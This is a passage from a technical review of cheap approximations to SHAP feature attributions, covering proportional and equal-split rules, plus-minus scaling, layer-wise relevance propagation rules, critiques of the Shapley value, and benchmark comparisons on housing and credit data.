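The March version of the paper contained another repair, the adjusted Gately value, which is absent from the current version. It places each attribution somewhere between the feature's stand-alone contribution and its removal contribution:

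(1 − θ) · a_i + θ · m_i, with θ = (D − A) / (M − A).

The mixing weight θ is the same for all features. The a_i sum to A and the m_i sum to M, so this choice of θ makes the attributions sum to D. A null feature has a_i = m_i = 0, so its attribution is zero.

In the three-feature game, A is −2, M is 6 and D is 2, so θ = 4/8 = 0.5. The attributions are therefore (6, −1, −3), halfway between (4, −1, −5) and (8, −1, −1). They equal the Shapley values.

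The Gately formula gives the Shapley value whenever every interaction involves the same number of features, s. M counts each interaction's dividend once for every member, while D counts it once, so M − A is s times D − A, and θ is 1/s. Each feature then receives its own effect plus 1/s of every interaction it belongs to, which is its Shapley value. ESENSC matches the Shapley value only when the interactions are pairs. In the earlier model f = 1.2x1x2x3 + 0.1x4, it gave the harmless fourth feature −0.05. The Gately formula has θ = 1/3 there and gives the exact Shapley values, (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1).

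When interactions involve different numbers of features, θ is a compromise between their Shapley shares. If we add the term 3x1x2x3 to the three-feature model, θ becomes 7/17, and the formula gives about (6.88, 0.24, −2.12), compared with Shapley values of (7, 0, −2). If all interaction dividends have the same sign, θ stays between 1/n and 1/2, and each attribution stays between a_i and m_i.

The difficulty is that interactions with opposite signs can cancel in M − A. θ can then fall outside the range 0 to 1, and the adjusted version falls back on proportional rules, which may fail in the same game. In an earlier example, the stand-alone and removal contributions were both 2, −1 and −2, and D was 1. Each pair of features there has a dividend of 2 and the three together have a dividend of −4, so M − A is zero and θ is undefined. The proportional rule and ROP both reverse every sign in that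 game.

Cancellation also causes problems in much simpler games. If features 1 and 2 have a joint dividend of +4, features 3 and 4 have one of −4, and there are no other interactions, then D − A and M − A are both zero. ESENSC gives the exact Shapley values for this game because it always gives each kind of contribution half the weight.

### Scaling positive and negative contributions separately

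Demographers use a different method, the plus-minus proportional adjustment, to make signed numbers sum to a required total. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, which describes the method in *Population Estimates* (2009), uses it for net migration, where some areas gain people and others lose them but the local estimates must add up to the state total.

In the bureau's example, three figures of 30, −50 and 30 sum to 10 but should sum to 15. The shortfall is 5, and the absolute values sum to 110. The method multiplies positive figures by 1 + 5/110, or 1.045, and negative figures by 1 − 5/110, or 0.955. This gives 31.4, −47.7 and 31.4 before rounding. Plain proportional scaling would multiply every figure by 1.5, changing them by 15, −25 and 15 to make up a shortfall of 5.

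For an explanation game, the figures are the stand-alone contributions and the required total is D. The adjustment is

r = (D − A) / Σ|a_i|,

and the rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + r and negative ones by 1 − r. In the three-feature game, r is 4/10, so feature 1 is multiplied by 1.4 and the others by 0.6. The result is

(5.6, −0.6, −3),

which is close to the Shapley values of (6, −1, −3). An unused column would receive zero and leave the other attributions unchanged.

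The improvement comes from the denominator. Positive and negative contributions cancel in A but not in Σ|a_i|, so the denominator is small only if every feature has a small effect on its own. The rule also has no factor of D, so attributions do not vanish near the baseline. The next table compares the rule with PARPA in some of the earlier games.

| Game | PARPA | Plus-minus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
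| Contributions 10 and −9, D = 15 | 150, −135 | 17.4, −2.4 | 17, −2 |
| Contributions 2, −1 and −2, D = 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 2.8, −0.6, −1.2 | 2.67, −0.33, −1.33 |
| Location and condition, D = 0 | 0, 0 | 34.3, −34.3 | 35, −35 |
| Logistic model, baseline 0.881 | 0.050, −0.006 | 0.192, −0.148 | 0.330, −0.286 |
| Contributions 10, −9 and 20; only the first two interact | 16.7, −15, 33.3 | 13.6, −5.8, 27.2 | 17, −2, 20 |

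If r is between −1 and 1, both multipliers are positive. Every attribution then keeps the sign of its stand-alone contribution and is at most twice its size, and the features keep their stand-alone ranking, including the position of null features. The condition holds exactly when the interaction total is smaller in magnitude than Σ|a_i|, which a practitioner can check from the same n + 2 coalition values.

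Outside that range, one multiplier is negative, which again reverses the order of the features it multiplies. With contributions of 1, −1 and −2 and an interaction total of 8, r is 2 and the rule gives (3, 1, 2), so the feature that contributed −2 now ranks above the one that contributed −1. If all the contributions have the same sign, the plus-minus adjustment is identical to the proportional rule, so it does not prevent reversal in games where two features lower the output separately and raise it together.

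The last row of the table shows a more common fault, which is that the rule divides the whole interaction total in proportion to |a_i|, regardless of which features interact. The third feature adds exactly 20 to every coalition but receives 27.2, because it has the largest effect alone and so gets the largest share of the interaction total. Like the proportional rule, this rule gives nothing to a feature that matters only in combination, and it is undefined if no feature has an effect alone.

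There seems to be no published test of the plus-minus adjustment on feature attributions, though one may exist under another name. The games in the table are small, and most have only pairwise interactions. They show that the rule avoids certain errors, but they provide little evidence about how accurate it is on a real model.

The bureau says the technique minimises the adjustments to the original figures. This is true if we square each change, divide it by the size of the original figure, and add up the results, so that a change of 1 counts for less in a large figure than in a small one. Hiraki and colleagues similarly prove that ESENSC, after setting the inactive features to zero, makes the smallest change to the boundary scores b_i that brings their sum to D, as measured by the unweighted sum of squared changes.

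This suggests applying the plus-minus adjustment to the boundary scores instead of the stand-alone contributions. The result would still be exact when features interact only in pairs, and null features would receive zero without a separate test for inactivity. In the model f = 1.2x1x2x3 + 0.1x4, it gives about 0.41 to each of the first three features and 0.07 to the fourth, which keeps its sign. This variant is untested, and it would not help with the triage model, where age would still receive all 10 points.

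### The same fault inside neural networks

Neural-network researchers encountered the small-denominator problem in 2015. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015) introduced a method that explains an image classifier's output by giving each pixel a relevance score. The method passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time, dividing the relevance that reaches each neuron among the neurons in the layer below.

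A neuron j receives a signed term z_ij from each neuron i below it, namely that neuron's activation times the weight of the connection. It adds these terms and a constant, called the bias, to get z_j, and then applies a non-linear function. If R_j is the relevance of neuron j, the basic rule passes

(z_ij / z_j) · R_j

down to neuron i. This is the proportional rule with z_ij in place of a_i, z_j in place of A, and R_j in place of D. The requirement that relevance should not be lost or created on the way down corresponds to efficiency, although the bias term absorbs some relevance.

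A negative ratio R_j / z_j is often correct here, unlike in an explanation game. Suppose neuron j has a positive activation that lowers the output, so that R_j is negative. An input that excites this neuron also lowers the output, so it should receive negative relevance.

Bach and colleagues point out that relevance can become unbounded when the denominator z_j is small. In many networks R_j shrinks along with z_j, which keeps the ratio finite. This happens, for example, if the basic rule applies at every layer and every neuron uses the ReLU function, which passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, a paper on tools for computing such explanations, notes that the basic rule is then equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, which explains deep networks poorly because their gradients are often noisy. But R_j need not shrink. If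 the procedure starts from an output probability, R_j is 0.5 when z_j is zero. In an explanation game, D and A come from different runs of the model, so D need not shrink when A does.

### The epsilon rule

The first remedy in the 2015 paper moves the denominator away from zero. The epsilon rule adds a positive constant ε, chosen by the user, to z_j if z_j is zero or positive, and subtracts ε if z_j is negative. The absolute value of the denominator is then never smaller than ε.

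The drawback is that some relevance disappears. Suppose a neuron has no bias and receives two terms, 10 and −9, so that z_j is 1, and let R_j be 15.

| ε | Relevance passed down | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150, −135 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 148.5, −133.7 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 75, −67.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 15, −13.5 | 1.5 |

A small ε prevents division by zero but leaves most of the inflation. An ε large enough to reduce the numbers to a sensible size discards nine tenths of the relevance in this example. Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all the relevance.

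The epsilon rule would be a poor repair for explanation games. It violates efficiency, and it does not prevent order reversal because the denominator keeps the sign of A. With ε = 1 in the game where v(2) varies, the attributions are (136, −135) when A is 0.1 and (−136, 138) when A is −0.1.

The 2015 rule counts zero as positive, but later papers often write the denominator as z_j + ε · sign(z_j). Many programming libraries return 0 for the sign of 0, so this denominator is 0 when z_j = 0, which is the case ε was added to prevent.

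In the same paper, Bach and colleagues handle an exact zero differently for an older kind of classifier, which counts typical patterns in an image. If the terms sum to zero, their method divides the relevance equally among the local image features, which conserves relevance. This does not help when the terms almost cancel, because the method still uses the ordinary ratio in that case.

### The alpha-beta rule

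The paper's other remedy separates the signs, as the plus-minus adjustment does. Write P for the sum of the positive terms and Q for the sum of the negative ones, and again ignore the bias. A positive term then receives

α · (z_ij / P) · R_j,

and a negative term receives

β · (z_ij / Q) · R_j,

where α + β = 1. Positive and negative terms never meet in a denominator, so cancellation cannot make it small. Both ratios lie between 0 and 1. As a group, the positive terms receive α · R_j and the negative terms receive β · R_j, which together make R_j.

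The attributions depend heavily on α and β. For terms of 10 and −9 and a relevance of 15, setting both to 1/2 gives (7.5, 7.5), so two opposed terms receive equal positive attributions. Setting α = 2 and β = −1 gives (30, −15), while α = 1 and β = 0 gives (15, 0), which ignores the negative term. The user decides how much weight negative evidence gets, whereas the plus-minus adjustment computes its multipliers from the contributions.

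The sign of β depends on which notation a paper uses. *Explainable AI Insights Into EEG Classification and Its Alignment to Neural Correlates*, which applies a related method to brain recordings, writes the rule with a minus sign before β and requires α − β = 1. The setting α = 2, β = −1 in the 2015 notation is α = 2, β = 1 in this paper's notation.

Applied directly to the three-feature game, the rule with α = 2 and β = −1 gives (4, −0.33, −1.67). All three signs are correct even though D and A have opposite signs, but this depends on D being positive. If D were −2 with the same stand-alone contributions, every attribution would change sign, so α and β would have to swap roles whenever D is negative. The attributions also shrink to zero as D approaches zero.

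The rule also gives the wrong total when all the terms have the same sign. With terms of 6 and 2 and a relevance of 12, it passes 24 to the positive terms, but there are no negative terms to receive the offsetting −12. The attributions are (18, 6), which sum to twice the correct total. A program would need to detect this case and use the ordinary proportional rule instead.

### Current versions for transformers

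Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain steps that the 2015 rules did not cover. An attention layer multiplies attention weights by values computed from the words and adds up the products. Both factors depend on the input, so a method needs a rule for dividing relevance between them. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations used relevance rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the network's other main blocks.

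*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of handling attention. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, but within each half it still divides relevance in proportion to signed products, with a small ε in the denominator. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules and the signed ε.

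*RelP* (2025) lists the basic rule, the epsilon rule and a gamma rule that gives extra weight to positive terms for ordinary linear layers. For layers that rescale activations by dividing by a standard deviation, it treats that standard deviation as a constant.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) avoids most of the divisions by multiplying each input by a modified gradient, which takes a single backward pass through the network. The paper describes the result as equivalent to the epsilon rule up to a rescaling of each layer. In a linear layer the gradient is the connection weight, so the calculation doesn't divide by a sum of signed terms. This works because a neuron's relevance contains its activation as a factor, which cancels the denominator, but explanation games have no such factor to cancel A.

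Making attributions numerically stable does not determine how to share a joint effect among the inputs. You et al. show this with the product y = x1x2x3 at the values 2, 3 and 4, where y is 24. If the network computes x1x2 first, splitting the relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication gives (6, 6, 12). If it computes x2x3 first, the result is (12, 6, 6), although the function is the same. The Shapley values against a background of zeros are 8 each and do not depend on the order of multiplication.

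They also tested both methods on BERT, a transformer language model, using two standard text-classification datasets. CP-LRP agreed more closely than AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one input is removed. AttnLRP has done better on tests that insert or delete many inputs in order of their scores. But leave-one-out scores, being removal contributions, are an imperfect standard when inputs interact. In the product example, each input has a leave-one-out score of 24, so the three scores sum to 72, three times the output.

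## Whether the Shapley value avoids the problem

The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions over all orders of the features, so it never divides by A and remains defined when A is zero. It also always lies between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. In the game with stand-alone contributions of 10 and −9 and a D of 15, feature 1 adds 10 if it comes first and 24 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 17, whereas the proportional rule gives it 150. Because of these bounds, a feature that always moves the prediction in one direction cannot receive an attribution with the wrong sign.

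*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that also satisfies strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large in one game as in another, its attribution is too. The proportional rule violates this requirement. In the earlier game with stand-alone contributions of −3 and 2, raising D alone lowered feature 2's proportional attribution, even though such a change never lowers a marginal contribution.

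### When the Shapley value changes the order

The Shapley value need not rank features by their stand-alone contributions. Consider

f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x2x3,

with an observation of all ones and a background row of zeros.

| Feature | Stand-alone | Removal | Proportional rule | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

On its own, feature 2 has a smaller effect than feature 1, but SHAP gives it a larger attribution. SHAP therefore lacks the order preservation that Hiraki and colleagues designed PARPA to have, although they use SHAP as their benchmark.

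This reversal has a justification that the proportional rule's does not. The difference between two features' Shapley values can be written as

φ_i − φ_j = Σ w(S) · [v(S with i) − v(S with j)],

summed over all sets S that contain neither feature. The weights w(S) = |S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! are positive and sum to 1. The difference is thus an average of direct comparisons, each of which adds either feature i or feature j to the same set.

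Features 1 and 2 in this model can be compared in two cases. When no other feature is known, feature 1 gives the higher output by 1. When feature 3 is known, feature 2 gives the higher output by 3. The Shapley value averages these differences, which puts feature 2 ahead by 1. It can therefore rank feature 2 above feature 1 only if feature 2 gives the higher output in at least one comparison.

The proportional rule can reverse the order of two features even when no such comparison supports the reversal. In the earlier game with stand-alone contributions of 4, −1 and −5, feature 1 gives a higher output than feature 2 by 5 when feature 3 is unknown and by 9 when it is known. The Shapley values of features 1 and 2 are 6 and −1, which differ by 7, the average of 5 and 9. Their proportional attributions are −4 and 1, because the rule multiplies every stand-alone contribution by the same negative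 factor, even that of feature 2, which does not interact with the other features.

### Opposite effects of one feature

Averaging has its own cost, which is that a feature's effects can cancel. Suppose a medicine raises a patient's risk score by 1 when taken alone but lowers it by 1 when the patient also takes a second medicine, which raises the score by 3 on its own:

f = x1 + 3x2 − 2x1x2.

For a patient who takes both medicines, the first has a Shapley value of 0, which is its stand-alone contribution of 1 plus half of the dividend of −2. The second receives 2, which is all of D. An unused column would also receive 0, so a score of zero does not prove that a feature is null. The first medicine would still score 0 if its stand-alone contribution were 100 and its share of the dividend were −100.

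In the bicycle-rental model, explaining the prediction against one background row at a time exposed the cancellation. That would not help here, because there is only one background row. The cancellation is visible, however, in the stand-alone contribution of 1 and the removal contribution of −1.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticize Shapley rankings more broadly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, they show that for some classifiers, exact Shapley values assign more importance to features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction than to features that are provably relevant.

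### Dropping negative interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that the Shapley value undervalues important features when interactions are negative. They define the interaction between features i and j, given a set T of known features, as the change in i's marginal contribution when j is also known:

I_ij(T) = [v(T with i and j) − v(T with j)] − [v(T with i) − v(T)].

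They prove that a feature's Shapley value is its stand-alone contribution plus a weighted sum of its interactions, with positive weights, so negative interactions lower it. In their view, negative interactions usually come from redundancy, where several features do the same job, or from saturation, where the output is already near its limit.

Their objection to efficiency concerns its economic justification. Players form the full group because they gain by joining it, so it makes sense to divide exactly what the group earns. This reasoning suits convex games, in which a player's marginal contribution never falls as the group grows. Chang and colleagues prove that a game is convex exactly when no interaction is negative. A model, by contrast, uses all its inputs whether or not they add anything to one another.

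One of their examples is

f = max(x1, x2, x3, 4x4) + max(6x5, 6x6, 6x7, 7x8),

with all eight features present and a baseline of zero. Feature 8 contributes 7 alone and feature 4 contributes 4, yet their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. Chang and colleagues call this counterintuitive. However, once feature 5, 6 or 7 is known, feature 8 adds only 1, whereas feature 4 still adds 3 when features 1 to 3 are known. The Shapley ranking is odd if we want the strongest single piece of evidence, but reasonable if we want to know which feature would be harder to replace.

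The Shapley value ranks feature 4 above feature 8 because it assigns each loss to the features that overlap. Efficiency alone does not require this ranking. The stand-alone contributions sum to 32 and D is 11, so any efficient rule must give some features less than they contribute alone. But the proportional rule is also efficient, and it gives about 2.41 to feature 8 and 1.38 to feature 4.

Chang and colleagues' alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), keeps the stand-alone contribution and the positive interactions but replaces every negative interaction with zero. It attributes 7 to feature 8 and 4 to feature 4. API equals the Shapley value in a convex game and always attributes zero to null features. It attributes 1 to the first medicine instead of 0.

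### What API gives up

API attributions need not sum to D. In the example with two maxima, no interaction is positive, so API returns the stand-alone contributions, which sum to 32 instead of 11. The sum can even have the wrong sign. If two features raise the prediction by 1 and 2 separately but lower it by 3 together, API gives (1, 2), and the explanation doesn't show that the prediction fell.

Attributions for a probability p and for its complement 1 − p should be the same size with opposite signs. The Shapley value has this property because it is linear, but API loses it, which is less obvious than its other losses. The next table uses the earlier logistic model with a baseline probability of 0.881.

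| Output explained | API | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.330, −0.286 | 0.330, −0.286 |
| 1 − p | −0.113, 0.503 | −0.330, 0.286 |

The interaction is +0.434 for p, so API keeps it, but −0.434 for 1 − p, so API drops it. Feature 1 therefore has the larger absolute attribution if a lender explains the probability of default, and the smaller one if the lender explains the probability of repayment.

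The API attribution against several background rows is also no longer the average of the attributions against each row. If a pair interacts by +2 against one row and by −2 against another, the interactions cancel in the combined game and do not affect the API attributions. Averaging the two single-row attributions would give each member of the pair an extra 0.5.

Chang and colleagues accept that a solution outside convex games need not be efficient. They also warn that removing all negative interactions could misrepresent some variables where a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression. This warning applies to most of the games discussed so far. API seems better suited to the narrower question of which features support the class that an image or text classifier has chosen.

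### The evidence for API

Their main experiments address that question. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 400 patches, ranked the patches by each method, and inserted them in order, highest attribution first, until the classifier's output probabilities almost matched those for the whole image.

| Method | Average number of patches needed |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 343 |
| Approximate Shapley value | 282 |
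| KernelSHAP | 272 |
| API | 203 |

Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. The most informative comparison for API is with the approximate Shapley value, which also samples orders of the patches but keeps every interaction. Dropping the negative interactions reduced the number of patches needed by about 28%, although API still needed half the image.

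In a test with a BERT classifier of film reviews, the approximate Shapley value highlighted only "hardly be" in one negative review, while API highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". The result is readable, but it is a single example that Chang and colleagues judged by eye.

In another test, however, which measured the output after inserting the top 30% of patches or deleting the bottom 30%, KernelSHAP sometimes scored better than API. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be because they used gradients to approximate the interactions. Computing the interactions exactly would take far more computation, and even the approximation took about three minutes per image with 30 sampled orders.

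All these tests check whether a method ranks the features that support a prediction first, not whether its scores have the right size or account for D. They therefore cannot show that the Shapley value fails to meet either requirement.

### Many efficient ways to share

Some alternatives to the Shapley value keep efficiency. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families of efficient rules that include the Shapley value. A rule in the Weber set averages marginal contributions over orders of the features, with any chosen probability for each order. A rule in the Harsanyi set divides the dividend of each group of features among the features in that group, with any non-negative weights that sum to 1. Equal probabilities or equal weights give the Shapley value.

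In the model f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x2x3, every rule in the Harsanyi set assigns 2 to feature 1, because that feature takes no part in the interaction. The rules can split the interaction's contribution of 4 between features 2 and 3 in any way, so the attributions range from (2, 5, 0) to (2, 1, 4). Feature 2 ranks above feature 1 whenever it receives more than a quarter of the interaction. The order reversal therefore depends partly on dividing the interaction equally.

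The Harsanyi set also helps to separate debatable attributions from indefensible ones. In the game with stand-alone contributions of 4, −1 and −5, attributions in the set range from 4 to 8 for feature 1 and from −5 to −1 for feature 3, while feature 2 always gets −1. The proportional rule gives (−4, 1, 5), and all three values are outside these limits. In f = 1.2x1x2x3 + 0.1x4, ESENSC gives the non-interacting fourth feature −0.05, whereas every rule in the set gives it 0.1.

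Il Idrissi and colleagues doubt that the usual axioms justify equal weights for models. For example, someone who knows the causal structure of the data might prefer orders in which causes come before their effects. For a user without such knowledge, symmetry seems a reasonable defence of equal weights. In a product such as 4x2x3, the two features play the same role in the formula, so any unequal split would need a reason from outside the model.

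They also give an example in which a proportional rule does better. The game divides the output variance, as described earlier, of a model that adds two features and ignores a third that is correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley values are 0.34, 0.5 and 0.16, so the unused feature receives 16% of the variance. A proportional rule applied to the removal side of the game gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Contributions in that game are never negative, so the ratios remain ordinary shares.

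### Reading the sign as a direction

A SHAP value's sign shows whether a feature's observed value raised or lowered the prediction relative to the background, on average over feature orderings. Readers often take a positive sign to mean that a higher value would raise the prediction. Sarpong and Commey found a similar claim in published applied papers, that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution.

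*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows the difference between a Shapley value and a slope with the model x1 − x2² at x2 = 4. If the background values of x2 are spread evenly from 2 to 5, x2² averages 13 and the Shapley value of x2 is −3. If they are spread evenly from 2 to 8, x2² averages 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The slope with respect to x2 is −8 in both cases, so raising x2 slightly would lower the prediction.

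One can allow for this by checking whether the observed value is above or below the background. Here, 4 is above the first average of x2 and below the second, which correctly implies a negative slope both times. Comparing with a single chosen case makes the check easier. In a test on house prices, *From Abstract to Actionable* found that such comparisons matched the expected direction more often than other methods did for floor area, grade and traffic noise.

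The correction fails if the model can change direction between the background and the observation. For a single feature with a background value of 0 and an observed value of 1, the models f = x and f = 3x − 2x² both go from 0 to 1, so the Shapley value is 1 in both. But at the observed value, the first has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −1.

### The impossibility theorem and the reply

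Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turn this observation into a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers every method that is efficient and that, in a model without interactions, scores each feature as if its part of the model stood alone. SHAP and ESENSC both meet these conditions.

For any attribution and any behaviour near the observation, some model has both, provided that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions and some background values lie outside that neighbourhood. The proof changes the model far from the observation, which alters the attribution but not the local behaviour. Someone who sees only the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to do better than random guessing when predicting whether raising the feature would raise the output.

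This is a worst-case result, and attributions may be more reliable for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider an average case, using models of the form ax^n − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the background, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of these models. For example, with n = 2 and background values spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, the signs differ in about 31% of them.

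They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, while simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks. These experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem, because the test used only the attribution and ignored whether the feature was above or below its background values, so it would fail even on a linear model.

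*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) reaches a related conclusion. It defines an explanation as informative if the explanation narrows the possible models to a less complex set. By this definition, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it is if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow.

Several of the same researchers later gave a constructive reply. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) points out that differences between a feature's SHAP values do show direction in an additive model, because each feature's SHAP value depends on that feature alone. If the SHAP value for age is −0.22 at 43 and zero at 53, the model would score the same patient 0.22 higher at 53.

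When features interact, changing a patient's age also changes the SHAP values of other features. If the SHAP value for age rises by 0.1 and the others fall by 0.3 in total, the prediction falls by 0.2. In one heart-disease example, the SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, but the model's prediction for one patient fell as that patient's age was increased.

They propose checking whether the model is nearly additive in a region around the observation. For each feature, they measure how much its SHAP values vary among cases with the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε on average for each of d features, an additive model approximates the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features, ε must be 0.0001 or less to guarantee a typical error of at most 0.1. They also propose showing how much the prediction changes for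 nearby cases when one feature varies, so readers can see when the SHAP plot is misleading.

This reply does not contradict the theorem, because it adds information that the attribution lacks. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend running the model on changed inputs. For one change to one feature, that takes one more run and shows directly how the output changes.

### What agreement with SHAP can certify

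If a rule that needs less computation gives exactly the SHAP values of a game, its scores have the same properties in that game and none of the proportional rule's faults. Scores that are only close to the SHAP values may not have all of these properties. For the fourth feature above, ESENSC gives −0.05, which is only 0.15 from the Shapley value of 0.1 but has the wrong sign.

Agreement with SHAP also concerns a single trained model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no feature ranking based on one model can be at once faithful to that model, stable under retraining and complete. The paper does not dispute that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly. A rule that matched SHAP perfectly would therefore be just as unstable under retraining.

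Agreement between methods also does not show that their scores match the effects of an intervention. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small neural network to classify the sentiment of film reviews from 116 internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. SHAP and two gradient-based methods ranked these features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But when Xie and Al-Moubayed altered the features inside GPT-2, SHAP's ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the sizes of the effects and no significant correlation with their directions. Part of the gap may arise because SHAP was applied to the small network, while the interventions were made in GPT-2.

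Finally, a score can describe a model correctly and still mislead readers about the world. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a diabetes test in which blood glucose depends on both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the patient's breakfast. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes, but it changes what a glucose reading means. A reading of 125 implies a 96% probability of diabetes after a carbohydrate intake of 20, but only 3% after an intake of 60. A large breakfast therefore receives a negative Shapley value. It would be wrong to conclude that eating more protects against diabetes, and a rule that agreed with SHAP but was faster to compute would invite the same mistake.

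## What the experiments show

Hiraki and colleagues compared the rules that need little computation with exact SHAP on housing and credit data. ESENSC, the corrected average of the two equal-split rules, stayed close to SHAP on both. The proportional rules, including PARPA, which switches weights to prevent order reversal, deviated widely and unpredictably from SHAP.

### The data and the models

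The housing data, California Housing, come from the 1990 US census. The models predict a district's median house value from eight features, including median income, the age of the housing, latitude and longitude. To study larger games, Hiraki and colleagues added columns of random numbers to these eight features. They used up to 16 features when comparing with exact SHAP, which at that size needs 65,536 coalition values per prediction, and up to 512 when measuring only running time.

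The experiments used an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and a neural network with two hidden layers. An automatic search chose each model's settings, including a tree depth between 2 and 10 for XGBoost. ESENSC is exact for trees of depth 2, but a tree of depth 10 can combine ten features, so its accuracy on XGBoost depends partly on which depth the search chose.

The current version of the paper adds HELOC, a dataset on applicants for home-equity credit lines, and a random forest as a third type of model. The experiments use 6 to 16 features. They take the first 1,000 rows of each dataset and compute attributions for predictions on the 200 rows (20%) held out for testing.

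### Measuring the distance from SHAP

The March version used a single measure of error, the absolute difference between a rule's attribution and the exact SHAP value, averaged over all features and predictions and divided by the standard deviation of the model's predictions. A result of 0.1 means that attributions are off by a tenth of that standard deviation on average.

Padding the data with random features lowers this number even if a rule gets no better. For example, if the average error is 0.1 on the eight real features and zero on eight random ones, the measure is 0.05. Most methods seemed to improve as the number of features grew, and Hiraki and colleagues suggest this dilution as a possible reason.

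The current version uses two measures instead. The normalised attribution distance is the rescaled distance between a rule's attributions and the exact SHAP values. The mean rank correlation is the correlation between the rule's ranking of the features and SHAP's, averaged over predictions. It is 1 if the rankings always match and −1 if they are always reversed.

Distance and rank correlation can each miss an error that the other shows. When the proportional rule gives (150, −135) instead of (17, −2), it ranks the features correctly, so only the distance shows the error. In the logistic model with a baseline probability of 0.881, the rule gives (−0.012, 0.056) instead of (0.330, −0.286). Both attributions are off by 0.34, not much more than if the rule had returned zeros, but the rank correlation is −1 because the rule reverses the order of the features.

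An attribution can have the wrong sign even when its error is small and the feature's rank is correct. For example, ESENSC gave a helpful fourth feature −0.05 instead of 0.1, a small error that left the feature in last place.

### How close each rule came

The March version plots its results as curves without listing the values, but the axes indicate their scale. For the neural network, the plot that includes Kernel SHAP has an axis that runs to 1.6 standard deviations. Without Kernel SHAP, all the other methods fit on an axis that runs to 0.5.

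The equal-surplus rule and ENSC each deviated noticeably from SHAP, but ESENSC was about as accurate as Permutation SHAP, which samples feature orders. This is expected from the algebra, since the equal-surplus rule and ENSC make opposite errors on pairwise interactions. The adjusted Gately value was also very close to SHAP for the neural network and slightly less close for XGBoost.

The proportional rules were accurate at some feature counts and far off at others. For XGBoost, PARPA and PAROP (the average of the two unrepaired proportional rules) deviated so much that Hiraki and colleagues left them out of a second chart to make the other curves readable. For HELOC, they had to plot PAROP on a separate axis.

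A few predictions may cause some of this irregularity. Each feature count requires a newly trained model, and an average over 200 predictions is sensitive to extreme values. In the earlier game with contributions of 10 and −9.9, the proportional rule's error for feature 1 was about 1,483. One such prediction among 200 would add 7.4 to that feature's average error, even if the other 199 were exact. A median would show whether the rule is usually accurate with occasional large errors, or inaccurate throughout.

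### Why the repair made little difference

On California Housing, PARPA did about as badly as PAROP. Hiraki and colleagues suggest that the remaining inflation explains this. The earlier two-feature game, with v(1) = 10 and v(12) = 15, shows why the two rules could have similar average errors.

| v(2) | A | PARPA's error for feature 1 | PAROP's error for feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9.9 | 0.1 | 1,483 | 739 |
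| −10.1 | −0.1 | 5 | 761 |
| Average | | 744 | 750 |

PARPA keeps all of the inflation on one side of A = 0, while PAROP keeps half on each side. If A is about equally likely to fall just above or just below zero, their average errors are almost the same.

This would also explain why the two curves look alike, but the experiments do not test that explanation. They also do not show how much the repair improved the original rule, because the March comparison includes PARPA and PAROP but not the plain proportional rule.

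PAROP's much larger errors on HELOC have at least two possible explanations. Predictions on HELOC with A close to zero may more often have a D of the opposite sign, which is the case PARPA handles well. Alternatively, the sum of the removal contributions, M, may be close to zero. PAROP divides by both M and A, while PARPA never uses M.

### Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP as competitors

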